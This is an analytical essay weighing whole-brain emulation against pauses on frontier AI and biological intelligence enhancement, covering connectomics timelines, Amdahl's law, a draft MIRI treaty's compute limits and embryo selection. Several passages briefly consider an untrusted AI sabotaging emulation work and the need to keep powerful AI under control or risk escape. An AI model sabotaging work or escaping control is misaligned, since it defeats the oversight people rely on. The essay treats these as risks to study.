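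Smith had not released his code when the article appeared, so it is hard to know how much of the flying comes from the connectome. Some of the other fly demonstrations that Mineault inspected had a flexible control program trained on top of the connectome. That program could have learned to produce the behavior without the connectome's help.

Professional researchers use the same tools. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used three Claude models to write parts of the code for its simulation of a fly's brain and nerve cord, and to produce figures. The study of compass reconstructions used Claude for programming, data analysis and literature searches. These tools save time, but missing data, rather than programming, holds up emulation.

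AI may do more good by helping researchers decide what to measure. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, built a program that proposes a function for each of the roughly 9,000 types of neuron in the fly's brain. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads 1,966 papers and extracts what experimenters have found about particular neurons. This covered 411 types.
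2. For each type, the program lists its connections, its links to the senses, and the known functions of related neurons. It leaves out anything already known about the type in question.
3. A language model uses this list to propose what the neuron does and which connections support the idea.

For neuron types whose function was already known, the proposals resembled published descriptions of the right neuron more than those of other neurons. Yin and Cardona also found a paper, published after they had downloaded their language model, which reported that a visual neuron responds more strongly to light when a fly loses its antennae. Their program had proposed that this neuron picks out visual objects only when there is little input from smell and other senses, and had named one of the neurons that suppress it.

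The match is impressive, but one match among 9,000 proposals is weak evidence. The method also depends on earlier experiments. When Yin and Cardona removed the known functions from the prompt and disguised the names of the other neurons, 77% of the proposals matched the literature less well. The method produces descriptions in words, which can help a biologist choose the next experiment but don't provide the synapse strengths a simulation needs.

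### What AI cannot hurry

Even after AGI arrives, brain emulation would probably take more than a year, according to the memo that put the cost of running one emulation at about $40,000 an hour. The best case is about six months, assuming about $10 billion of equipment, simulations that reveal most of the rules by which neurons change, and success at every step on the first try.

Most of that time goes to physical work. AI could reduce the number of experiments by choosing more informative ones, but each would still require waiting one to three months for lab-grown neurons to mature. AI shows more promise for speeding up simulations of the molecules inside a synapse, because it could reduce both the number of simulations and the computation each one needs.

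Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many workers or robots a project has. The microscopes are a larger obstacle. Manufacturers produce a few hundred suitable ones a year. Even with optics that nobody has yet built, scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000, and scanning it in three months would require about 64,000. They are fairly simple machines, so a large factory could make them, but it would first need a supply of lasers, cameras and lenses.

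Researchers would then have to test the whole process on mice, because they would get only one attempt at each human brain. Careful researchers might also want to test on monkeys and watch how the emulations behave over a long period, but neither fits into six months.

Schons has other reasons to doubt that AI will greatly shorten the schedule. People acquire much of the skill in this field over years in the lab and cannot easily write it down for an AI to learn. Specialized equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions that take time to settle. A discovery could also add work. If an accurate model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, faster tracing would help little.

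### Why the gains do not multiply

If AI makes one stage of a project 80 times faster and another 10 times faster, the stages that AI does not affect soon take up nearly all the time. Multiplying the two speedups to get 800 therefore overstates how much faster the whole project will go.

E11 Bio (2024), adapting Wellcome's figures, estimates that mapping a mouse brain would take five years of imaging, two of alignment and tracing, and 7 to 15 of proofreading. If these stages ran one after another, they would take 14 to 22 years. Making proofreading 84 times faster would cut that stage to a month or two, but the project would still take a little over seven years, so it would be only two to three times faster.

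Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the total speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose emulation would otherwise take 25 years, and AI makes 70% of the work 20 times faster. The remaining 30% still takes 7.5 years and the accelerated part takes about 0.9, so the total is about 8.4 years. The table gives the total for other cases.

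| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 13.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 70% | 11 years | 8.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 90% | 7 years | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 6 years | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |

If AI speeds up 70% of the work, making that work instant rather than 20 times faster saves less than a year. Extending AI's help from 70% of the work to 90% saves almost five years. A robot that could reliably cut and stain tissue would therefore shorten the schedule more than another excellent tracing program.

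Nobody has measured the share for emulation, so the 70% is only an illustration. The formula also treats the list of steps as fixed. AI might speed up the work more than the table shows if it found a way to skip whole rounds of experiments, and less if failed experiments added new ones.

AI tools would probably speed up AI research more than emulation research, because less of AI research involves waiting for chemical processes. If AI made 90% of AI research 20 times faster, that research would go about seven times faster overall, compared with three times for emulation research in the 70% case. An AGI that was 15 years away would then arrive in about two years and the emulation in about eight. The gap would shrink from ten years to six, but AGI would still come first. Seven times may be too high, because AI research has physical limits too, such as the supply of chips, but the order would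 stay the same even if both fields sped up equally.

### The window before AGI

This strategy can work only if, at some point, researchers using the best AI then available could finish an emulation before AI outgrows human oversight.

Better AI shortens both D and W. With today's tools, D is probably still around two decades, while W may be only a few years. With the AI that the memo imagines, D falls to about a year, but by then AGI has already arrived and W may be close to zero. An AI that could do 95% of the work on emulation, including deciding what to measure and working out why a model had failed, would already meet many people's definition of AGI.

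The best reason to hope for a window is that some of the tools are narrow. PATHFINDER only assesses the shapes of neurons, so it poses no danger by itself, yet it removed much of what was then the most expensive step in mapping a brain. If similar programs could predict synaptic strengths from images or run a tissue laboratory, D might fall substantially without any increase in general ability. AI would then have to remain controllable for perhaps five or ten more years.

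But the remaining problems look less suited to narrow tools. Tracing has thousands of worked examples and a right answer that people can check, while the rules by which neurons change over days have neither. According to the memo, solving these problems requires AI close to AGI, so little of this work can happen earlier, and AI is unlikely to stall at just the level where it can build emulations.

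A window would be more useful if the slow physical work were already complete when it opened. A project that already had microscopes, a mapped mouse brain and trained staff could use a year of excellent AI much better than one that still had to order equipment. Someone would have to pay for this preparation years in advance, without knowing whether the window would ever open.

AI developers could also choose to create one. A company whose AI could nearly automate all research, but which did not trust that AI to design its successor, could assign it to emulation instead. This is close to Salamon's proposal. The company would already own the scarcest resource, the AI's labor, and $10 billion of equipment is small next to the hundreds of billions that the industry spends on AI. Emulation also suits an AI that people don't fully trust, because they can compare the product with a living brain.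 That check is far from perfect, since a slight error in how an emulation learns, whether accident or sabotage, might take months to show.

The company would need a reason to use its AI for emulation. It could instead assign the AI directly to safety research, which might produce results within weeks and would not require anyone to die in a scanner. Emulation looks better only if people cannot judge the AI's safety research but can judge whether an emulated person is sane and honest.

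Competition makes the choice even harder. A company that spent a year or more on emulation would lose that time for improving its own AI while its rivals kept improving theirs, and its emulations would be slower and more expensive than the AI it already had. It could accept this delay if it had a lead of several years, or if every other developer had also stopped.

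## A long pause on frontier AI with emulation as its goal

If every developer of frontier AI (the most capable models) paused, emulation would only have to arrive before the pause ended. Most people who still argue for emulation-first therefore argue for a pause too. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, an online proposal to simulate a brain's growth from the embryo onward instead of scanning an adult brain, is typical. It says the project is unlikely to finish before superintelligence, but could still work if governments paused work on superintelligence for a long time, or paused it briefly while human-level AGI did the engineering.

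A pause also needs a goal such as emulation. Stopping AI development doesn't remove the danger, so supporters have to explain what will be different when development resumes. A reader commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) wrote that the benefit of a pause comes from using the extra time for something in particular. The newsletter's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now works mainly on making a halt more likely. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), consider a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction but list among its drawbacks that it is "not a complete strategy". They suggest that a single international project like CERN might later develop AI cautiously, and mostly defer the question of what to do after a halt.

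### Emulation or enhanced humans

Some people at MIRI doubt that extra time alone would be enough. A comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder, as saying that the present civilization would not achieve alignment, meaning AI whose goals reliably match people's, even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thinks people would have to become more intelligent first, because today's institutions cannot tell real progress from bogus progress.

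In MIRI's account of its 2024 strategy, Nate Soares, who has long helped lead the institute, proposes that researchers stop pursuing de novo AGI and instead pursue either human emulation or human cognitive enhancement. He argues that regulators would struggle to judge when AI had become safe enough for development to resume, while these alternatives carry far lower risks and have much clearer criteria for success. According to the same document, he and Yudkowsky both want people to pursue cognitive enhancement, "e.g., via uploading", and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

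Soares is probably right that regulators could judge an emulation more easily than a superintelligence, but the criteria are less clear than he suggests. Regulators would have to decide how long to watch an emulation for errors in learning that appear slowly before trusting it with anything important.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since put more weight on biology. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes enhancing humans as the most promising use of a shutdown. It recommends investigating several non-AI routes and invites biotechnology experts to get in touch, but does not mention emulation. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the halt to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human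 minds.

The people who clearly prefer emulation are mostly writers in online discussions. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* considers genetic enhancement too slow, and fears that anyone able to connect useful silicon to neurons could use the same silicon to build superintelligence. The commenter therefore considers emulation the most likely to work, provided nobody builds superintelligence first. Another commenter, on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, ranks a moratorium first, uploading second and superintelligence built through machine learning last.

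MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does not require either ending. The paper suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. Emulations could help meet those conditions by doing the alignment research, but governments would still have to decide when the research was finished.

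### How long the pause would have to last

The pause would have to last long enough to build the emulations, test them, and let them do their work. If it began in 2027, building alone would take about 20 years by Schons's optimistic date for a generic emulation, and 37 years by Sandberg's median date of 2064. Dalrymple's 15-year plan is faster, but its uploads probably could not form memories. Yudkowsky and Soares think even enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, and the same is presumably true of emulated researchers. A 25-year pause is therefore near the short end of what emulation needs without help from stronger AI.

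Suppose a pause has a constant yearly risk h of collapsing. The probability that it lasts T years is e^(−hT), which gives these results:

| Length needed | h = 1% | h = 2% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 92% | 85% | 67% | 45% |
| 15 years | 86% | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 25 years | 78% | 61% | 29% | 8% |
| 40 years | 67% | 45% | 14% | 2% |

For even odds of lasting 25 years, the yearly risk has to be below 2.8%.

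Scher and colleagues borrow many provisions from arms-control treaties, so h can be roughly estimated from how long those treaties lasted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 lasted 14 years, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted 30, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted about 31. Their average is 25 years. If the risk of ending were constant, h would be 4% a year, and a pause would have a 37% chance of lasting 25 years.

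That may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out treaties still in force, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons despite it. A pause on superintelligence fails the first time anyone builds a superintelligence, so it has to meet a stricter standard than arms control has ever met.

A narrower halt would not leave enough time to map a mouse brain at the speeds researchers expect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without making others do the same, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

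Strong AI could greatly shorten the pause needed. In the earlier illustration, where AI makes 70% of the work 20 times faster, a 25-year project takes about eight years. At a yearly collapse risk of 5%, the chance that the pause lasts long enough rises from 29% to 67%. But people would have to keep the AI under control for those eight years. If k is the probability that they do, using AI is the better choice when 0.67k is greater than 0.29, so k must exceed 43%. If the yearly collapse risk is only 1%, k must exceed 84%.

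So the more fragile the pause, the stronger the case for using powerful AI to finish quickly. But that comparison favors using AI by treating a loss of control as no worse than the end of the pause. If the pause's collapse would give humanity another chance to negotiate and an escaped AI would not, k has to be higher.

It also matters when the pause begins. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's strategy asked at what point it would be best to stop, since later models could help more with uploading research but would be more dangerous to have. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because, they argue, once someone has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of that work. METR's October 2026 assessment suggests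 Anthropic's models now speed up AI research considerably. A pause that began today would leave emulation researchers with better tools than one that began in 2025, but it would be harder to police.

### What the draft treaty would let emulation do

Pause proposals usually restrict computing hardware, because data centers are easier to find than ideas. Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) calls for hard national and international limits on computation, verified by security features in the hardware. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could keep using existing models, but could not spend more than 10²³ operations on training them further. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility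 open to inspectors.

An emulation would exceed several of these limits. Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and an emulated person does all three. They define a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters through a learning method. An emulation's synapses change as it learns, so inspectors could reasonably decide that it is in training whenever it is awake. At 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would pass the limit that requires approval in about nine hours and the limit above which training is banned in about five weeks.

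| Subject | Rule in the draft | One emulation at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored hardware | At most 16 H100-equivalents | Needs 10,000 to 40,000 |
| Training that requires approval | Above 10²² operations | About 9 hours, if learning counts as training |
| Banned training | Above 10²⁴ operations | About 5 weeks, on the same reading |
| Connections between chips | Inspectors may limit their speed | Chips must stay synchronized, 10,000 steps a second |
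| Better AI chips | Restricted research | Running costs stay high |

Of these limits, the one on connections between chips could hinder emulation the most. Slow links between chips let a data center run existing AI models while making it impractical to train new ones, so Scher and colleagues list them as a tool for inspectors. An emulation's chips have to stay synchronized, so slow links would slow it down or stop it.

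The restrictions on chip research would also keep emulations expensive to run, because that price would fall mainly through cheaper memory and processors. Scher and colleagues would restrict advances in both and let the treaty's governing council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. A pause could give researchers the decades they need to build an emulation while preventing the hardware progress that would let them run very large numbers of emulations.

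Most of the earlier work would face fewer obstacles. Microscopes and tissue laboratories would need no exemption, and the draft encourages AI research on specific applications such as scientific discovery, which should cover programs that trace neurons. Yudkowsky has said that he would exempt AI used only for biology and not trained on internet text. A blanket ban could do more harm. A commenter on *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* pointed out that a general pause would also stop successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and the author agreed that a pause should target general-purpose models.

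Brain mapping itself is less secure. In their notes on restricted research, Scher and colleagues mention connectomics and brain-inspired AI as fields that governments might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The treaty's technical body would then classify the work as controlled or banned. Controlled work could continue under monitoring. Member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned work, so a ban would end an emulation program.

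An emulation program would therefore need permission written into the treaty or granted later. The draft lets the head of the technical body approve exceptions for activities that seem safe, including training runs larger than the ban allows, but the United States and China could each veto any exception. If a project exceeded the limits without an exception, the draft would presume that its AI development aimed at superintelligence. Other members could respond with sanctions and, in an emergency, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility.

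Inspectors would have good reason to be strict, because 20,000 H100s running at full speed could complete a banned training run in about 14 hours. One precaution would be to disable the circuits that make these chips so fast at training AI, which brain simulation can't use anyway. The same run would then take almost nine days on the chips' slower general-purpose circuits. Inspectors on site would have more time to notice it, but they would still have to check continuously that the chips were simulating a brain.

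The draft already includes suitable methods for this, such as cameras, power measurements, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Rerunning part of an emulation would be a problem if emulations are conscious, because inspectors would briefly create a second copy of someone.

### Erosion, leaks and a race for emulation

The survival calculation assumes a constant risk, which is optimistic if AI keeps getting easier to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations when the pause begins would need only 10²² a little over four years later. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, could do that in about a week.

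This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing. The restrictions would have to hold algorithmic progress to about 20% a year to preserve the hundredfold margin for 25 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, and three secret inventions of that size would use up the whole margin.

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, and in an emergency its head could do so immediately for up to 30 days. But it could not keep lowering them forever, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and are certain is undesirable. Emulation researchers would be racing against the limits' declining effectiveness throughout the project.

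An emulation program might also contribute to progress in AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than AI does, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. The brain is the best place to look for one, and an emulation program has to work out how neurons learn. An AI built on its findings might need little computing power, in which case limits on large training runs would not stop it. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, is already looking for the brain's "core algorithm".

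A pause would help with part of this problem. AI companies could not legally build on partial results, and the project could keep its work on learning rules secret inside a monitored facility. But secrecy would be hard to maintain for decades among the thousands of people that a human emulation would need. It would also make the project harder for outsiders to check, and a rival government would want to check it thoroughly.

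The leak is more likely to matter if the project relies on machine learning to fill gaps in the brain model. If builders cannot measure how a type of neuron changes over a day, they can train a network to do something equally useful in its place. The result may work well but be less human, and AI developers could use the same technique to turn an incomplete brain model into a capable AI. An inspector would struggle to tell whether the project was building an emulation or that kind of AI.

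Governments might also race each other to build emulations. A country that could copy its best scientists and officers would have an obvious military use for the copies, and a treaty that banned AI but exempted emulation would leave emulation as the most promising way to get ahead. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* accepts that simulated humans would face the same competitive pressure as AI, but argues that they would be safer under it. That may be true of honest emulations of well-chosen people, but it is less reassuring if a government chooses copies for their obedience and skips slow sanity tests to finish first.

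The equipment would at least be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about the least one emulation would need. A factory with thousands of microscopes would be conspicuous too. This makes a joint project more plausible, in which the United States and China would share the scans, choose the people to copy and watch each other's facilities. It would also reduce the incentive to leave the treaty, although a country could still leave with the data once the work was nearly complete.

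In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one participant thought that uploads would give the world only a few more years. They argued that even the nicest person might accidentally destroy humanity, for instance through a physics experiment, if given superhuman intelligence and millions of subjective years. Another replied that more capable minds should be better at avoiding such mistakes, and suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly. The danger is much smaller if the emulations stay at human intelligence and about five times human speed, as current hardware estimates imply. But such emulations would take longer to solve alignment, so the pause would have to last longer.

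### Political support at the end of 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force as of December 2026, and AI companies are still releasing more capable models. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, published in May, still treats lack of political will as the usual objection. It argues in response that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, and that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement could change governments' minds quickly.

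That is a fair reply to anyone who calls a pause impossible, but it does not make one likely soon. People can also worry about AI without supporting a pause. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies went on building more powerful systems. In a survey of AI researchers that year, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The question did not cover whether they would accept a ban on their own research.

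Elected officials have also shown concern without committing to a halt. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was, while senators and their staff took notes. This level of interest surprised and encouraged MIRI, and helped persuade the institute to concentrate on policy.

Polls of the public need the same care. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is frightening or moving too fast and still oppose a treaty that puts Chinese inspectors in American data centers. To measure support for this kind of pause, pollsters would have to mention its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several, including the loss of useful AI abilities, the end of the American lead, possible leaks of sensitive information, and losses for industry and financial markets. For emulation, pollsters would also have to explain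 that the halt might last 25 years or more, and that researchers would spend part of that time preparing to scan people who would die in the process.

A pause could also end legally before an emulation was ready. According to MIRI's summary, a member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the others could try to make sure that it kept no means of building superintelligence. Members would review the agreement every three years, so a pause that covered a 25-year emulation project would have to survive about eight reviews and several changes of government in Washington.

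MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the full draft at once. In the path it describes, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training that each could verify only after taking these steps. The early steps would make a later halt easier to enforce but would not slow AI down, so they would give emulation no extra time.

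## Emulation compared with biological intelligence enhancement

The rival plan to emulation, which Yudkowsky and Soares now favor, is to make biological people more intelligent and let them handle the arrival of AI. Yudkowsky favors it because he thinks today's researchers would probably fail at alignment even with decades of extra time.

If he is right, the first emulations might not help much. Twenty copies of an existing researcher, running at five times human speed, would do more work but would be no better at spotting a bad idea, whereas a more intelligent person might be.

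Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked at MIRI, compares methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). His goal is to create many people who are seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody ever has. He chose that level because he thinks alignment depends on philosophical problems that the current population cannot solve in the time available.

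He also explains why easy methods are unlikely to work. If a simple change made brains smarter with no drawbacks, evolution would probably have produced it already. Researchers therefore have to find a change that evolution could not have produced, such as one that requires much stronger selection than occurs in nature, or one that it would not have favored, such as a gain in intelligence that reduces fertility. In his view, most drugs, brain training and non-invasive stimulation meet neither condition.

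### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only method already on sale. A clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, and the parents have the embryo with the highest score implanted first.

Carl Shulman, who also helped develop the case for emulation-first, and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate of the gains from embryo selection. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), they calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add an average of 11.5 IQ points compared with choosing at random. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That requires a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ between people, and existing scores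 explain far less.

The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos is

G = i(n) × r × 15/√2.

Here i(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and the √2 appears because siblings have half the genetic variance of the general population.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, estimates that a perfected score of the present kind would explain 14% of the variation in IQ within families. The public score available when the critique appeared explained 4.9%. The formula then gives these average gains in IQ points:

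| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (50%) | Perfected present-day score (14%) | Public score (4.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Going from one embryo to ten helps more than going from ten to a hundred, because the best embryo so far becomes harder to beat. A weak score reduces the gain further, because the embryo with the highest score is often not the best one. The independent writer Gwern reached similar figures with older data: about 3 points from ten embryos with 2016 predictors, and a ceiling of 9.

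Commercial scores have improved since then. One score, whose developers keep its formula secret, explains about 16% of the variation on a short reasoning test. When corrected for the test's measurement error and limited to differences between siblings, its results imply a gain of about 7 points from selecting among ten embryos. Nucleus Genomics projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If that is the difference between the lowest and highest embryos, the best would be only about 7 points above the average.

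Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says that ranking does not work with fewer than five embryos, which makes selection a poor fit for infertile couples. The formula suggests that the gain shrinks gradually as the number of embryos falls, with no cutoff, but a gain of one or two points is hardly worth the trouble. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies used Europeans.

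The price is modest compared with that of emulation. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo and that an IVF cycle starts at around $15,000, so one cycle with ten embryos would cost about $40,000.

Raising the IQs of 100,000 children by 6 points would do little for AI safety. The number with IQs above 145 would rise from about 135 to about 470, but millions of adults already score that high, so a project that needed such people could hire them today.

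### Eggs, sperm and edited genomes

Larger gains require either many more rounds of selection or direct changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm. Benson-Tilsen calls these methods germline engineering and writes that this is "the way that will work."

Lab-grown eggs and sperm would remove the shortage of embryos. Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight considers them a priority for that reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. But the table shows that even a thousand embryos would add only about 13 points with a perfected present-day score. The bigger advantage is that selection could be repeated without waiting for each generation to grow up. Technicians would choose the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Five rounds of picking the best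 of ten might add about 30 points, minus whatever was lost as the score became less accurate.

*Iterated embryo selection*, an online reference article, describes making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle to the technique. Older Metaculus forecasts put the first birth from such cells between 2033 and 2036.

Benson-Tilsen favors a related method that selects among dividing cells instead of embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles the parents' chromosomes. If technicians could trigger it in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could select the cells with the highest polygenic scores and repeat the process. He estimates that raising a score by ten standard deviations would take a few months and cost about $100,000 per genome. If the score explains a ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is √(1/9) = 1/3, so IQ would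 rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. With the score that explains 4.9%, the same selection would add about 33 points.

Neither figure reaches his goal of seven standard deviations. If the children averaged 3.3 and varied as much as other people, roughly one in 9,000 would reach seven. The estimate also assumes that the small effects of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond the range researchers have observed, which nobody can test without creating the children.

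Gene editing could reach the same genomes more directly, but each variant has a very small effect. For height, Porneso says one copy of a variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimeter. Since people carry two copies, making someone five centimeters taller would require edits at 25 to 250 places in the genome. Editing would also require knowing which variants cause the difference. Selection can use a variant that is merely close to the causal one, because embryos usually inherit the two together, but editing that variant would have no effect.

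Embryo-editing tools are getting better. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that base editing caused far less chromosome damage in early human embryos than earlier CRISPR experiments had. D'Agostino reports that Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the method is not ready for use in reproduction. Anomaly thinks that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away".

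According to Benson-Tilsen, the main obstacle is making an engineered cell able to develop into a healthy baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that help determine which genes are active. A cell that has spent months in a dish has the wrong marks, and researchers do not fully understand how to restore the right ones.

According to Rao, a four-member working group at the 2024 Foresight workshop thought that $10–100 million could lead to the birth of an engineered baby in less than five years. Two of the members worked at Bootstrap Bio, a startup in the field, and a third was Benson-Tilsen, so the estimate came mostly from people already committed to the approach.

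### Changing adult brains

Adult enhancement would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The workshop group estimated that editing genes in living brains could become technically feasible in five to eight years, at a cost of more than $100 million. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The edits would miss many cells, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. Getting the editing tools into the brain is difficult, and they can damage DNA.

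Brain-computer interfaces are further along as medical devices. Neuralink says it eventually aims to enhance humans. But a link to a computer does not obviously make anyone better at hard conceptual problems, because programmers do not know what signals would help neurons think. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. He guesses that a large effect within one brain would require more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. The workshop group estimated that a useful interface would cost over $1 billion and take more than five years. Juan Benet of Protocol Labs expected transformative interfaces within three decades.

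Other proposals are even less developed. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into a brain, or doctors might use signaling molecules to restore a childlike ability to learn. One commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, who had spent several years researching enhancement, thought transplants would be harder than Benson-Tilsen supposed, because badly connected neurons can do more harm than missing ones. The commenter was more hopeful about interfaces.

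Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) answers the objection that AGI will arrive too soon for germline engineering, and explains why adult methods might also take decades. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the huge number of people already alive. Adult treatments have no such data, so researchers would have to treat a volunteer and wait perhaps a year to get one data point. Animal experiments can help test safety, but not effects on human-like intelligence. He says he would probably join a Manhattan Project for adult enhancement if one existed, but he doubts that smaller efforts would work sooner than waiting for a generation of engineered children to grow up.

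After a successful treatment, an enhanced adult would also need time to become an expert. In the survey comments, one participant guessed that training in a new field might take them about ten years.

### Twenty years of growing up

Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years between birth and useful research. A commenter on his 2026 funding appeal, *New cause area*, says 20 to 25. People born from embryos chosen now would therefore start contributing between about 2042 and 2052. If the workshop group was right about an engineered baby by 2029, the first strongly enhanced researcher could start work between 2044 and 2054.

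These dates overlap with Schons's date of the late 2040s for a generic emulation and come before Sandberg's median of 2064. Childhood is slow but predictable, whereas nobody knows how long it will take to work out how neurons learn. But the first engineered baby would be only one person, and clinics would probably wait to see that the child was healthy before making thousands more.

Critics say both plans are too late. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* wrote that enhancement is clearly much slower than developing superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be confident of AGI within 15 years, because today's models get most of their abilities by imitating people. He concedes that germline engineering is almost useless if AGI arrives that soon.

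He also calculates what a faster program would be worth. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and that enhancement would prevent a catastrophe if it came first. Having it ready in 40 years instead of 50 then reduces the risk by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points.

With a 10% yearly chance, the benefit falls to about 1 point. The calculation applies equally to emulation, so it supports starting early on a slow solution but does not show whether to choose emulation or enhancement. It also assumes that enhanced people will succeed.

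### The case for each

Benson-Tilsen's main argument for enhancement is that it starts with a working human brain, whereas an emulation project has to build one from nothing. He accepts that emulation would work eventually, but he expects it to take longer than germline engineering and calls emulation "very dangerous".

Like other critics, he worries that partial results could speed up AGI. He adds that a very intelligent person still has only one brain, while software can spread to more hardware. He also worries about an emulation's values. The structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with what people want, but they would be harder to model accurately because they vary more from place to place than the cortex does. If builders filled the gaps with whatever seemed to work, the emulation might think like a person but want different things.

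Enhancement also has risks, and the workshop group's list includes changed values, poor mental health and concentration of power. Smarter people could also build unsafe AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, says several people have raised this objection with him. He thinks enhancement would probably reduce the risk overall, and he suggests that a credible way to make people smarter would weaken the excuse for racing to AGI. He does not expect that effect to be large, and companies that want AI for profit would have little reason to stop.

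The best argument for emulation over biological enhancement is that emulations can be copied. A project that emulated one excellent researcher could run many copies of them, while every enhanced child needs a family, an education and two decades to grow up. The copies would start with the original's training and could work faster than biological people.

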